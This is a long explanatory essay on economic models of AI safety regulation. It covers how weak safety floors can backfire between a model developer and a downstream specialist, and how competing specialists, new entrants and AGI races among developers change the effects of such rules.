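Both theorems hold the revenue share fixed, at any value strictly between 0 and 1, and assume quadratic costs and linear revenue. Laufer and colleagues expect similar results for other cost functions but have not proved them. The results also depend on the specialist adding a fixed amount to whatever it receives. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, firms instead top up to a fixed target, so a floor below the unregulated level changes nothing.

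### Who moves first

A weak floor can backfire only if the developer chooses first and can leave a safety gap for the specialist to fill. If the two firms chose simultaneously, a weak floor would change nothing in the example. The specialist could not react to a cut in safety, so the developer would lose the full revenue from any safety it dropped and would keep adding 0.25.

The advantage belongs to whichever firm moves first, whether developer or specialist. If the specialist had to commit first and neither firm could earn anything from an illegal product, the specialist could add no safety and leave the developer to reach the floor. The order matters less under the joint floors. With each firm adding 0.5, neither could gain by changing its choice, even if both chose at the same time.

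A weak floor also does harm only if the developer knows about it before investing. If the developer has already built an AI model with 0.25 of safety when a regulator announces a floor of 0.4, it cannot remove that safety in the economic model, and the product still reaches 0.5. The floor would then do no harm until the developer designed its next AI model. This suggests that the first years after a law passes could be a poor guide to its effect on incentives.

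### Whether the regulator enforces the floor

Real regulators, unlike the one in the model, miss things, and the two results respond differently to that.

Doubts about enforcement make backfiring less likely. Suppose the product has a weak safety floor of 0.4, and the specialist learns whether the regulator will enforce it before it moves, while the developer has to guess. The developer then cuts its safety only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 80%. But if the developer is certain of enforcement and the regulator doesn't enforce the floor, the result is worse than anything in the table. The developer adds nothing, the specialist adds only its usual 0.25, and the product is half as safe as it would have been with no law.

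The commitment result depends much more on enforcement, because both firms can profit by cheating. With floors of 0.5 and 1, a specialist that added only 0.25 without being caught would make 0.5 instead of 0.4375. A developer that ignored its floor while the specialist still had to meet the product's floor would make 0.6607. If the largest possible fine is a firm's whole profit, the regulator has to catch a cheating specialist more than one time in eight, and a cheating developer more than one time in three. The developer needs closer supervision because the specialist will make up the developer's shortfall. A regulator that tested only finished products would miss the developer's violation, since the products would all pass.

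*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shares the assumption of perfect enforcement, with audits and fines large enough to deter any violation.

### Whether the specialist can repair what the developer leaves undone

In the model, the specialist can replace any safety the developer omits, unit for unit. A real specialist may be unable to do this, and the effect on the results depends on whether the regulator can detect the gap.

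A safety floor may not backfire when the specialist cannot make up for the developer's cuts. Suppose the specialist in the example cannot add more than its usual 0.25 of safety. If the developer cut back, the product could fall below the floor and earn nothing. For any floor up to 0.5, the developer therefore does best to keep adding 0.25, and the floor does not backfire.

If the regulator can't tell the difference, poor repair makes matters worse. Suppose the specialist's work beyond its usual 0.25 is only half as effective, because it substitutes for something the developer should have done, but the regulator and the hospitals still count it in full. With a floor of 0.4, the developer adds nothing and the specialist adds 0.4. The regulator and the hospitals count the product's safety level as 0.4, but its true level is 0.25 plus half of 0.15, or 0.325.

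A floor of 0.6 also backfires under these assumptions, because the product appears safer than the unregulated 0.5 but its true safety level is 0.425. Every floor between 0.375 and 0.75 backfires in this way, and at 0.75 the specialist is about to quit. The theory's reassuring result that only weak floors backfire therefore depends on the specialist being able to do the developer's safety work as well as the developer could, or on a regulator being able to tell when it has not done so.

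## What simulations show about the size of the effects and the cost in performance

The proofs show that some weak floors backfire, but not how many do or how much they reduce safety. To explore this, Laufer and colleagues programmed the firms' best choices and solved the game for thousands of combinations of floors. Each simulation solves the same equations with different numbers, and none uses random events or data from real companies.

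### One market under 105,651 pairs of floors

The first simulation uses the basic market from the earlier examples, with an even split of revenue. Laufer and colleagues raised the developer's floor and the product's floor in steps of 0.005, taking the product's floor up to 2.5. (They give 1.25 as the highest developer's floor, but 105,651 games is the count for a grid that goes up to 1.5.)

The harmful floors form a small patch on the resulting map, where the product's floor is a little below 0.5 and the developer's is low or absent. The floors that raise both firms' profits form a larger patch, where the developer's floor is between 0.25 and 0.75 and the product's is between 0.5 and 1.5. Calculated from the model's formulas, the harmful patch has an area of 1/48 and the profitable one has an area of 1/12, four times as large. On this grid, roughly 800 pairs of floors (under 1%) are harmful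 and roughly 3,300 (about 3%) raise both firms' profits.

These percentages depend on where the grid stops, so they are not the chances that a real law would backfire or help. If Laufer and colleagues had stopped at a product floor of 0.5, about one pair in six would have backfired. Legislators also don't pick floors at random. Those reluctant to burden companies may well choose a standard close to what companies already do, which is where the harmful floors are.

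All 105,651 games take place in a single market with the same costs, prices and revenue share, so the number of games can also make the results seem broader than they are.

### When the firms can renegotiate their shares

The second simulation lets the revenue share vary. It covers 507 pairs of floors and 98 values of δ between 0.01 and 0.99, for a total of 49,686 games. Laufer and colleagues tried three rules for how the firms agree on a share once they know the floors:

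- Under utilitarian bargaining, the firms choose the share that gives the highest combined profit.
- Under Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, they choose the share that gives the highest product of the two profits.
- Under egalitarian bargaining, they choose the share that is best for whichever firm makes less.

Laufer and colleagues report both backfiring and mutual gain under all three rules. They say the backfiring is confined to "a narrow set of parameter values with modest safety impacts" and the mutual gains are more widespread. Combined profit is highest with floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the product.

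Bargaining prevents some of the harm, as the formulas show for a floor on the product alone. With a fixed even split, a floor of 0.4 backfires. But a developer with a share just under 0.4 would have no reason to cut its safety, because it would do less safety work without the floor and so would save less by stopping. The firms would agree on about that share under any of the three rules. Their combined profit would be 0.74, compared with 0.75 without regulation, and the product's safety would stay at 0.5.

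This remedy requires a larger cut in the developer's share as the floor approaches the unregulated level. At a floor of 0.45, the share would have to fall to 0.2. Firms would still accept this under the utilitarian rule, which considers only combined profit. They would reject it under the Nash and egalitarian rules because the developer would earn only 0.18, and the product's safety would fall to 0.45. At a floor of 0.49, the share would have to fall to 0.04, and the floor would backfire even under the utilitarian rule.

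This may explain an inconsistency in the March 2025 preprint. Laufer and colleagues report that backfiring occurs under all three rules, but in a later figure caption they describe it as not visible under utilitarian bargaining. Their grid has product floors of 0.45 and 0.5 and nothing in between, so it could easily miss the narrow range in which utilitarian bargaining fails.

### How wide the harmful range is

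In a market with unit costs and no interaction cost, the harmful range can be calculated exactly. Suppose only the product has a floor, θ_D.

1. Without the floor, the developer adds δr_β/2 of safety and the product reaches r_β/2.
2. The developer's profit from safety is then δr_β²/2 − δ²r_β²/4, which is its share of the revenue minus its costs.
3. If the developer adds no safety and the specialist brings the product exactly to the floor, the developer gets δr_βθ_D and pays nothing.
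4. The second plan is better for the developer when θ_D is above r_β/2 − δr_β/4.

A floor is therefore harmful when

r_β/2 − δr_β/4 < θ_D < r_β/2

The range is δr_β/4 wide, which is also the most safety the product can lose. In the March 2025 appendix, Laufer and colleagues derive a matching bound for the game with safety alone, δr/4c₀, where c₀ is the developer's cost of safety. The range is wider when c₀ is low, because the developer then supplies more safety without regulation and can withdraw more.

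The formula holds as long as the specialist still makes a profit when the developer invests nothing in safety. When both prices are 1, this is true throughout the range for any δ up to about 0.73. With a larger share, the developer must do some safety work at the higher floors in the range, or the specialist will leave. The specialist is easier to exploit because it also earns revenue from performance. If safety were the only attribute, the condition would hold throughout the range only for δ up to 0.5, an even split.

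| Price of safety | Developer's share | Unregulated safety | Harmful product floors | Largest loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.450 to 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 to 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.325 to 0.50 | 0.175 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.090 to 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.075 to 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.035 |

A powerful developer makes backfiring worse. Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the safety-only game at several revenue shares.

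### Why the price of safety matters

Cutting the price of safety from 1 to 0.2 shrinks the harmful range to a fifth of its width. With an even split, a badly chosen floor can reduce the product's safety by up to a quarter at either price, but the absolute loss is much smaller at the lower price because the product has less safety to lose.

The same floor can also have opposite effects in different markets. With an even split, a product floor of 0.4 lowers safety by a fifth when customers pay 1 for each unit, but raises it from 0.1 to 0.4 when they pay 0.2. This is a problem for a regulator who wants one standard for every use of a general-purpose model. In the March preprint, Laufer and colleagues give the example of a developer that serves three specialists, all facing a floor of 1.2. Safety falls in two of the three domains and in total.

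Laufer and colleagues note that if customers pay nothing for safety, a floor cannot reduce it, because there is none to begin with. In the example with an even split, the specialist could fund a product floor of up to about 0.43 from its performance profits, and all of that safety would be new.

The danger that regulation will backfire is therefore greatest in markets that already reward safety, and smallest where the case for regulation may seem strongest. But a low price also gives firms less reason to want regulation. In the example, the best pair of floors raises each firm's profit by 0.0625, or about 17%, when the price is 1, but by only 0.0025, or about 1%, when the price is 0.2. At a price of zero, any floor that requires safety work just costs the firms money.

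Whether real customers pay for safety therefore matters a great deal, but the simulations can't settle this because none of their parameters comes from market data. The results show how the harmful range changes with the price of safety, but not how wide it is for medical software or any other product.

### What a floor does to performance

When the interaction cost is zero, a floor does not change performance unless it is strict enough to threaten the specialist's profits. When the interaction cost is not zero, the effect depends, as in the proof of backfiring, on the ratio of the specialist's interaction cost to its cost of performance, c_αβ/c_αα. At a ratio of 0.5, performance falls by half a unit for each unit of safety that the law forces the specialist to add, and at −0.5 it rises by half a unit.

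A developer that drops its safety work also avoids the interaction cost, so it adds more performance than before when the ratio is positive. In the following examples, calculated from the model's formulas, both firms have unit costs and the same interaction cost, both prices are 1, revenue is split evenly, and only the product has a floor.

| Interaction cost | Product's floor | Final safety | Final performance |
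|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| −0.5 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

Since the two firms have the same ratio, the finished product's performance depends only on its total safety, regardless of which firm supplied that safety. With an interaction cost of 0.5, raising safety from 0.33 to 0.4 lowers performance by about 0.03. The weak floor of 0.3 makes the product less safe but slightly improves its performance. When safety and performance are complementary, the floor of 0.9 makes the product both less safe and less capable than it would be without a law.

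Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that floors on both firms increased safety and performance together in some of the settings they modelled. This happens when the interaction cost is negative. It can also happen with no interaction cost if the floor is very strict and the developer has to add extra performance to keep the specialist in business. In the basic example, moderate floors on both firms leave performance unchanged.

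The loss of performance also has a limit, because the specialist's contribution can't fall below zero. When the interaction cost is 0.5, the specialist stops adding performance once the product's floor reaches 0.5, which leaves the product with the 0.25 that the developer contributed. Somewhat higher floors don't reduce performance further, but the specialist's profit falls to zero at a floor of about 0.68.

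### When one firm supplies safety and the other performance

In the March 2025 preprint, Laufer and colleagues simulated this kind of specialisation by varying the interaction cost under four regimes: no floors, a floor for the developer, a floor for the product, and both floors.

With a safety floor on the product alone, the developer invested only in performance, and the specialist raised the product's safety to the required level. As the interaction cost rose, the specialist lost its reason to improve performance and worked only on safety. With a safety floor on the developer alone and a very high interaction cost, the developer supplied the safety and the specialist supplied the performance. Laufer and colleagues call this division of work "divide-and-conquer" because neither firm has to pay the high cost of pursuing both attributes.

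With safety floors on both firms, investment in performance fell as the interaction cost rose. When the interaction cost was negative, the floors mattered less, and both firms exceeded the required level of safety. The developer also exceeded its own floor when there was no floor on the product.

Some of the specialisation in these simulations is arbitrary. With no floors and a high interaction cost, the firms invested only in performance, but Laufer and colleagues explain that investing only in safety would have been just as profitable, since customers paid the same price for each. The specialist's choice of performance under a strict developer floor is arbitrary in the same way. The developer's choice under a product floor has a firmer basis, because the developer earns nothing from safety work that merely saves the specialist trouble.

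Specialisation may also be less effective in practice than in the economic model, where the interaction cost applies only to what a single firm adds. If the developer supplies all the performance and the specialist all the safety, neither pays any interaction cost, however high it is set. In the notes tool example, a medical software firm could then make a very capable general model safe as cheaply as a basic one. If more capable models are harder to make safe, the specialist's costs should rise with the performance of the general model it builds on, but the equations leave this out. A product floor may therefore cost the specialist more, and drive it out of the market sooner, than in the simulations.

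## What changes in models with competing firms

The games so far have one developer and one specialist. Real developers usually sell to many firms that compete with one another, and they face competitors of their own. Adding rival specialists gives a model in which weak floors never backfire. But when the developer has a rival, a rule that binds only the larger developer can move customers to a less safe one.

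### One developer and several rival specialists

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. For example, competing travel agencies might use the model in customer service chatbots. A chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it might give unqualified legal advice to someone who asks about cancelling a booking, and the agency could then lose its reputation or pay a penalty. Only the agencies bear these accident costs.

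The game has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each specialist bargains separately with the developer over an access fee.
3. Each specialist decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The specialists decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

A specialist's cost per sale is

a + b/sᵖ

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident penalty, s is the effective amount of safety data, and p sets how quickly accidents fall as data grows. The formula follows neural scaling laws, the observed pattern in which a model's errors fall as a power of the amount of training data. A specialist's own data counts in full towards s. The developer's data counts for less, because the developer did not collect it for that specialist's task.

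Each additional data point costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the one before. A specialist therefore adds data until s reaches a target at which one more point would cost as much as it saves. If the developer has already done more, the specialist needs to add less data to reach the same target. In the central paper, by contrast, the specialist adds a fixed amount regardless of how much the developer has done.

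For example, suppose there are six agencies, accidents cost each of them 16/s in profit, and each data point costs 1. Each agency's target is then s = 4, where another point would save about 16/4² = 1, the same as its cost. Suppose also that the developer's data counts only as its square root, so the developer needs 9 data points to contribute as much as 3 of an agency's own.

### Why specialists can invest too much and the developer too little

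The developer gains from safety only through the share of the agencies' savings that it recovers in fees. In the example, one more unit of contribution saves each agency 1 in data costs, or 6 in total. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the developer collects half of that, or 3. It therefore contributes 1.5, the point at which another unit would cost it 3. Each agency then adds 2.5 to reach its target of 4.

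The industry would be better off if the developer contributed 3, because the agencies would together save 9 while the developer would spend 6.75 more on data. But the developer would recover only 4.5 in fees, so it does not make the investment. The agencies would be willing to pay more as a group, but each one bargains alone and has no reason to pay for savings that go to its rivals.

Fees charged per token (the small chunks of text that a language model processes) make this worse. They raise the cost of each sale, so an agency that pays them loses customers to its rivals and will therefore agree to pay less. If the agencies' services are close substitutes (0.75 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the developer recovers only about 36% of the savings and contributes 1.08.

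The agencies have the opposite problem. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The agency gains from those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. With services this similar, the industry's profit would be highest if each agency stopped at 2 instead of 4. Tsoy calls this competition in safety investment, and it can lead rival specialists to invest more than would be best for their joint profit.

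The agencies may still invest too little once the effects on everyone else are counted. If customers' gains from lower prices also count, the best total is about 3.7, which is still below the agencies' total of 4. But this measure leaves out direct harm to customers, so Tsoy adds uncompensated harm in an appendix. If each accident does customers as much uncompensated harm as it costs the agency, and enough data could prevent all of it, the best total in the example rises to 5, and the agencies would be investing too little.

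Adding competitors does not necessarily make each firm safer. If only two of these agencies were in the market, each would aim for a safety level of about 5.3. With six, each has fewer sales and thinner margins, so it gains less from preventing accidents. However, more agencies give the developer more reason to invest in safety, which benefits all of them.

Competition over timing can also work against safety. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, even where firms that maximised their joint profit would choose the right time. They also find that a firm may wait too long so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments.

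### What the floors do

Tsoy proves that a floor on the finished product changes nothing if it is at or below the specialists' target. If the floor is higher, the specialists add enough to reach it, and the developer contributes at least as much as before. Tsoy also proves that a floor on the developer alone does not change the specialists' target. The specialists add less if the developer adds more, but the total never falls.

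The table applies both results to the six agencies. Changes in profit are relative to the market with no floor.

| Floor | Developer's contribution | Each agency's addition | Final safety | Change in developer's profit | Change in each agency's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | – | – |
| Product, 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Product, 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | −2.00 | −1.33 |
| Developer, 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2.25 | +0.75 |
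| Developer, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | −12.85 | +1.05 |

In the central paper's game, any developer floor that requires extra work makes the product safer. Here, a developer floor of 3 leaves the product as safe as before, because the agencies cut their own work by the same amount. The floor still raises the industry's total profit by 2.25, because it moves the work to the firm that can do it once for everyone. But a regulator who measured only the developer's model would see its safety double and might wrongly conclude that customers were safer.

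In the central paper, a developer with no floor of its own gains when the specialist has to do more. In this model, the developer loses 2 under the product floor of 6, because the extra data makes its AI model less valuable to the agencies and they pay lower fees.

A product floor can also make the developer do more. With 24 agencies like these and no law, the developer would supply about 4.6 and the agencies would add nothing. A product floor of 5 would lead the developer to supply 5, because the agencies would otherwise have to buy the missing data and would pay less for access.

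Very strict floors can still lead the specialists to stop using the AI model, or the developer to leave the market, once accidents, data and fees cost more than the model is worth.

### Why weak floors do not backfire

Tsoy attributes the backfiring in the central paper to its quadratic costs and to its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The two models also differ in other ways. The last column of the table shows whether each difference separately explains the backfiring, based on changing one assumption at a time.

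| Assumption | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy | Does the difference prevent backfiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the developer | A percentage of revenue, set before anyone invests | A fee based on what the model is worth to the specialist, set after the developer invests | Yes |
| Value of extra safety | The same for every unit | Falls as safety rises | Yes, if specialists do some of the work |
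| Competition among specialists | None | Several rivals | No |
| Accident costs | Count only through revenue | Specialists pay them | No |
| Effect of safety on usefulness | Can make performance dearer or cheaper | None | No |

Competition is the easiest factor to rule out. Specialists compete less when their services are less similar, and Tsoy's theorems hold however small the similarity is. Competition changes the target, but the specialists still add whatever is needed to reach it.

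Who pays for accidents does not explain the result either. In a version of Tsoy's model where the law moves part of the existing liability to the developer, the developer passes the cost on through higher fees, and neither investment nor profits change. In that version the two sides also bargain over the specialist's safety data, which gives the developer more control over what happens downstream.

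The difference also cannot come from whether safety lowers usefulness. In Tsoy's model, more safety data never makes the chatbot less useful, but the central paper's floors backfire even when the interaction cost is zero.

The cost functions matter because the specialist's costs in Laufer and colleagues' model depend on how much it adds, while each unit of safety always earns the same. Laufer and colleagues expect the same result with cubes and higher powers in place of squares. Under Tsoy's scaling law, each additional unit of safety is worth less, so the specialist has a target level of safety. A developer that cuts its safety below that target cannot use a weak floor to make the specialist do more, because the specialist would have raised safety to the target anyway.

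Even if the specialist has a safety target of its own, a floor can backfire when the developer would have supplied all the safety without a law. Suppose the two firms equally split accident costs of 16/s, where s is the product's total units of safety, and each unit costs the developer 1/8 and the specialist 1. Without a law, the developer supplies 8 units, which costs it 1 in safety work and 1 in accidents. The specialist's own target is only about 2.8, so it adds nothing. Under a product floor of 7, the developer could stop its safety work, leave the specialist to meet the floor, and pay about 1.14 for accidents, as long as the specialist earned enough elsewhere to stay in the market. The product would then have 7 units of safety instead of 8.

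The way specialists pay the developer prevents even this. Changing only the payment in the central paper's basic market isolates its effect. The specialist now keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a flat fee, which the firms settle after the developer has invested. The fee is half of what the specialist has left after its own costs. Without regulation, the developer adds 0.25 of safety and the specialist adds 0.5, for a total of 0.75.

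Now suppose the product has a floor of 0.7 and the developer cuts its safety by 0.1. The specialist has to add 0.55, so its costs rise, its revenue falls, and the fee drops by about 0.051. The developer saves only 0.04, so it loses money by making the cut.

The argument works for any floor that the unregulated product would pass, and it does not depend on the shape of the cost functions:

1. A floor takes options away from the specialist and never adds any, so it cannot increase the amount that the firms have to divide.
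2. If the developer keeps to its unregulated plan, the product passes and the fee stays the same.
3. Every other plan earns the developer no more than it would have earned without the floor, so the developer has no reason to switch.

### Can bargaining explain the difference?

In the simulations by Laufer and colleagues, floors still backfired when the firms could negotiate their revenue shares. This seems to contradict an explanation based on bargaining, but those firms negotiated before anyone had invested. Once they had agreed on a percentage, the developer could cut its safety and leave the specialist to pay for the difference. In Tsoy's model, the developer cuts safety before the firms negotiate, so the specialist can respond by demanding a lower fee.

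A safety floor can still make the product less safe when the firms negotiate after the developer invests, if they divide revenue by percentage. This happens in a version of the central game with safety alone, where each unit of safety earns 1 and both firms have unit costs and equal bargaining power. With no floor, the developer adds about 0.21 of safety, the product's safety reaches about 0.55, and the developer makes about 0.13. With a floor of 0.5, the developer adds only about 0.17, the product's safety falls to 0.5, and the developer makes about 0.17.

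The floor helps the developer here because it makes up for the specialist's underinvestment under revenue sharing. Under a flat fee, the specialist keeps all the extra revenue from its work, so it already invests as much as is best for both firms, given what the developer has done.

Bargaining therefore prevents backfiring only if the developer ends up paying for the work it leaves to others. A large hospital group might be able to negotiate such a deal after testing a model. A small software firm that pays a published price probably could not, although it might switch to another developer. If customers neither negotiate such a deal nor switch, the developer can cut safety without losing much income, and the central paper's warning applies again.

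Tsoy's calculations assume that access to AI changes a specialist's costs only slightly, so that no firm drives another out of business. They also cover routine errors that more data can reduce, and leave out catastrophic risks.

### A new developer with lighter safety obligations

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models competition between an incumbent developer and a new entrant. It examines how much training data the entrant needs to perform as well as the incumbent. The incumbent may have far more data, but it has to be safer because the public and regulators watch it more closely.

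Each company trains a linear regression. Researchers use this simple statistical model because its errors shrink with more data in much the same way as those of large language models. Every question has a best-performing answer and a safest answer, and the company chooses which one to use as the label for each training example. Using more safe labels makes the trained model safer but moves it away from the best-performing answers. Increasing safety therefore directly lowers performance, whereas in the central paper a company can pay for more safety without changing performance.

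The safety rule in this model is a cap on how far a company's answers may stray from the safest ones, so a lower cap is stricter. With unlimited data, the trained model falls between the two sets of answers in proportion to the labels. If a fraction x of the labels are for performance, the losses are:

Safety loss: x²L

Performance loss: (1 − x)²L

L is the largest possible loss, which depends on how much the two sets of answers disagree. The company uses as many performance labels as its cap, τ (tau), allows, so its performance loss is (√L − √τ)². In the table, L is 1.

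| Cap on safety loss | Share of performance labels | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no restriction) | 100% | 0 |
| 0.64 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | 20% | 0.64 |

The first improvements in safety are cheap. Lowering the cap from 1 to 0.64 costs the company only 0.04 in performance, while lowering it from 0.25 to 0.04 costs 0.39. (The last row follows from the formula but falls outside the theorems on market entry, which assume that the cap lets a company use performance labels at least half the time.)

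### How much data the entrant needs

An entrant with no cap can use performance labels throughout. Its loss then falls steadily as it collects data, so the entrant eventually matches the incumbent, even if the incumbent has unlimited data. How much data this takes depends on the scaling exponent. Jagadeesan and colleagues use 0.34, an estimate from research on language models. With that exponent, tightening the incumbent's cap from 0.64 to 0.25 reduces the data the entrant needs by a factor of roughly 200. This factor is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

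If the incumbent's data is limited, there are three stages:

- While the incumbent's dataset is small, the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent. Lack of data hurts both companies more than the safety labels hurt the incumbent.
- In a middle range, the entrant's requirement grows only as the 0.75 power of the incumbent's dataset. If the incumbent collects 16 times as much data, the entrant needs about 8 times as much.
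- Once the incumbent's dataset is large enough, its safety labels account for most of its loss. More data barely helps it, and the entrant's requirement stops growing.

The entrant's advantage shrinks if it also has a cap. Suppose the incumbent's cap is 0.5625 and the entrant's is 0.64. With unlimited data, their performance losses would be 0.0625 and 0.04, so the entrant could lead by at most 0.0225. The entrant needs more data as the caps get closer. Halving the possible lead multiplies the data it needs by about 8 when the lead is large, and by 15 or more when the lead is small. If the caps are equal, no finite amount of data is enough to catch an incumbent with unlimited data.

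### Rules that bind only large developers

Regulators sometimes exempt smaller developers from safety rules so that the rules do not protect the largest companies from competition. In this model, the exemption makes entry easier, but Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that it reduces safety and could start a race to the bottom.

The formulas show how a stricter rule for the incumbent could make users less safe. Suppose the entrant has no cap and enough data to bring its performance loss down to 0.1. If the incumbent's cap is 0.64, its performance loss is 0.04 and it keeps its users, who face a safety loss of 0.64. If a regulator then tightens the cap to 0.25, the incumbent becomes much safer, but its performance loss rises to 0.25 and its users switch to the entrant, where the safety loss is 1.

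With a single developer, as in the central paper, a safety floor on that developer alone can never reduce safety, because the specialist has no other model to build on. But if specialists can switch to an exempt developer, the product may lose both the safety the rule required and the safety the first developer would have provided without it.

Giving the entrant a looser cap, instead of none, would limit the harm. At a cap of 0.64, users who switched would be no worse off than before the regulator tightened the rule. But the entrant would need more data, so the regulator would give up some competition.

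The danger depends heavily on how users behave. The published version of *Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) assumes that all users want the same things, that they choose only by performance once a company has met its cap, and that companies do not compete on price. In the central paper's terms, the price of safety is zero above the cap. If hospitals would pay more for a safer model, the incumbent could keep some of them despite its weaker performance.

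The model also does not cover what happens after entry. An entrant that took most of the incumbent's users would probably attract the same scrutiny as the incumbent and might cross the size threshold in the law. It would then have to replace some of its performance labels with safe ones, and its advantage would shrink. How much harm it did before then would depend on how quickly users switched to it and how soon the rule applied to it.

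## What models of AI races show about safety and speed

In the models so far, a firm spends money or gives up performance to improve safety. In a race, it also loses time. Safety research and capability research use the same chips and staff, so a developer that does more safety research does less capability research, and a rival may reach the most valuable technology first.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in 2016. In their model, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) describe it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety, a number from 0 to 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster. If the leader adds too much safety, the runner-up does better by cutting its own and overtaking. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most safety the leader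 can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to do this is its lead in capability divided by how bad losing is compared with a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and a loss half as bad as a disaster, the winner's safety is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that telling teams how their capabilities compare can make disaster more likely.

### One budget for safety and speed

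In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

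In some models of AI races, dividing the same total resources among more developers shifts more of those resources into speed and makes catastrophe more likely once somebody reaches AGI. The added danger therefore doesn't depend on newcomers bringing in more money. Each of two equal developers has half the chance of winning and can take at most the other half from its rival, while each of five has a fifth of the chance and can take up to four-fifths from its rivals. A developer's own safety work also matters most if it wins, which is less likely with five.

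Developers expect to gain from AGI until their number passes a critical size, after which they expect to lose but race anyway. As an invented example, suppose a safe win is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every developer loses 20 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. With two developers and a 10% risk of catastrophe, each expects to gain 4.5 from the prize and lose 2 from the risk, for a net gain of 2.5. With six developers and a 20% risk, each expects to gain 1.33 and lose 4, for a net loss of 2.67. All six would be better off if nobody reached AGI, but a developer that quits still faces the catastrophe and has no chance of the prize, so its expected loss rises to about 4.

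Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which developers deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. Both results count against the idea that a large enough shared danger will make everyone hold back.

Extra resources for each developer always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of developers. Extra resources can lower the risk when that number is below the critical size, but raise it above that size. The reason is probably impatience. Developers that expect to gain from AGI spend on speed partly to shorten the wait, and if extra resources shorten it anyway, they can put more into safety. Developers that expect to lose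 hold back a little to delay the bad outcome, but extra resources bring it closer whatever any one of them does, so holding back achieves less. A tax on computing power could therefore lower the risk in a crowded market and raise it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of developers and then supporting those that remain.

### A race with numbers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) numerically models a race among three developers during a takeoff period. The takeoff starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without any rule, each developer allocates 45% of its computing capacity (compute) to serving customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

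Throughout the takeoff, a catastrophe could destroy the value of all three companies. The danger is greater when AI is more capable or improving quickly, and smaller when developers have built up more safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. Slower development lets developers learn more before they reach each level, but it also exposes everyone to each level for longer. In Gan's main case, the benefit of the extra learning outweighs the danger from the longer exposure.

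Arriving first helps a developer win a commercial prize but does not guarantee it. A year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Suppose a developer considers speeding up enough to arrive one month sooner:

1. Its expected payoff rises by 0.25% because it waits a month less, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning improve.
2. Its extra speed makes a catastrophe more likely. But it is one of three developers, so the total danger rises by only a third as much as if all three had sped up.
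3. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would improve the chance of survival by about 8.3%, which is three times its gain from speed.
4. Under a common rule, all three speed up or slow down together and nobody gains a lead. They would accept another month of delay for any improvement above 0.25%.

Gan's common rule limits every developer to the same share of compute for capability research, set at the level that maximizes their joint payoff. It lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. The limit is only 0.06% of compute, but Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the 69 months that share is more than all the compute a developer had at the start.

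The rule includes only what the developers stand to gain or lose. It leaves out what people would gain from getting better AI sooner and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

### Why a safety floor does so little in this race

Gan also tests a safety floor, a rule that makes every developer use a minimum share of its compute for safety but does not restrict research. The table's last column and its takeoff times under the two safety floors follow from his formulas.

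| Rule | Compute on safety | Compute on capability research | Takeoff (months) | Risk of catastrophe | Safety knowledge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 18 | 75% | 1.6 |
| Safety floor of 10% | 10% | 59% | 17 | 67.5% | 1.8 |
| Safety floor of 25% | 25% | 75% | 16 | 53.6% | 2.2 |
| Common research limit, at most 12 months' delay | 5% | 7.7% | 30 | 47% | 2.6 |
| Common research limit, any delay | 5% | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% | 5.9 |

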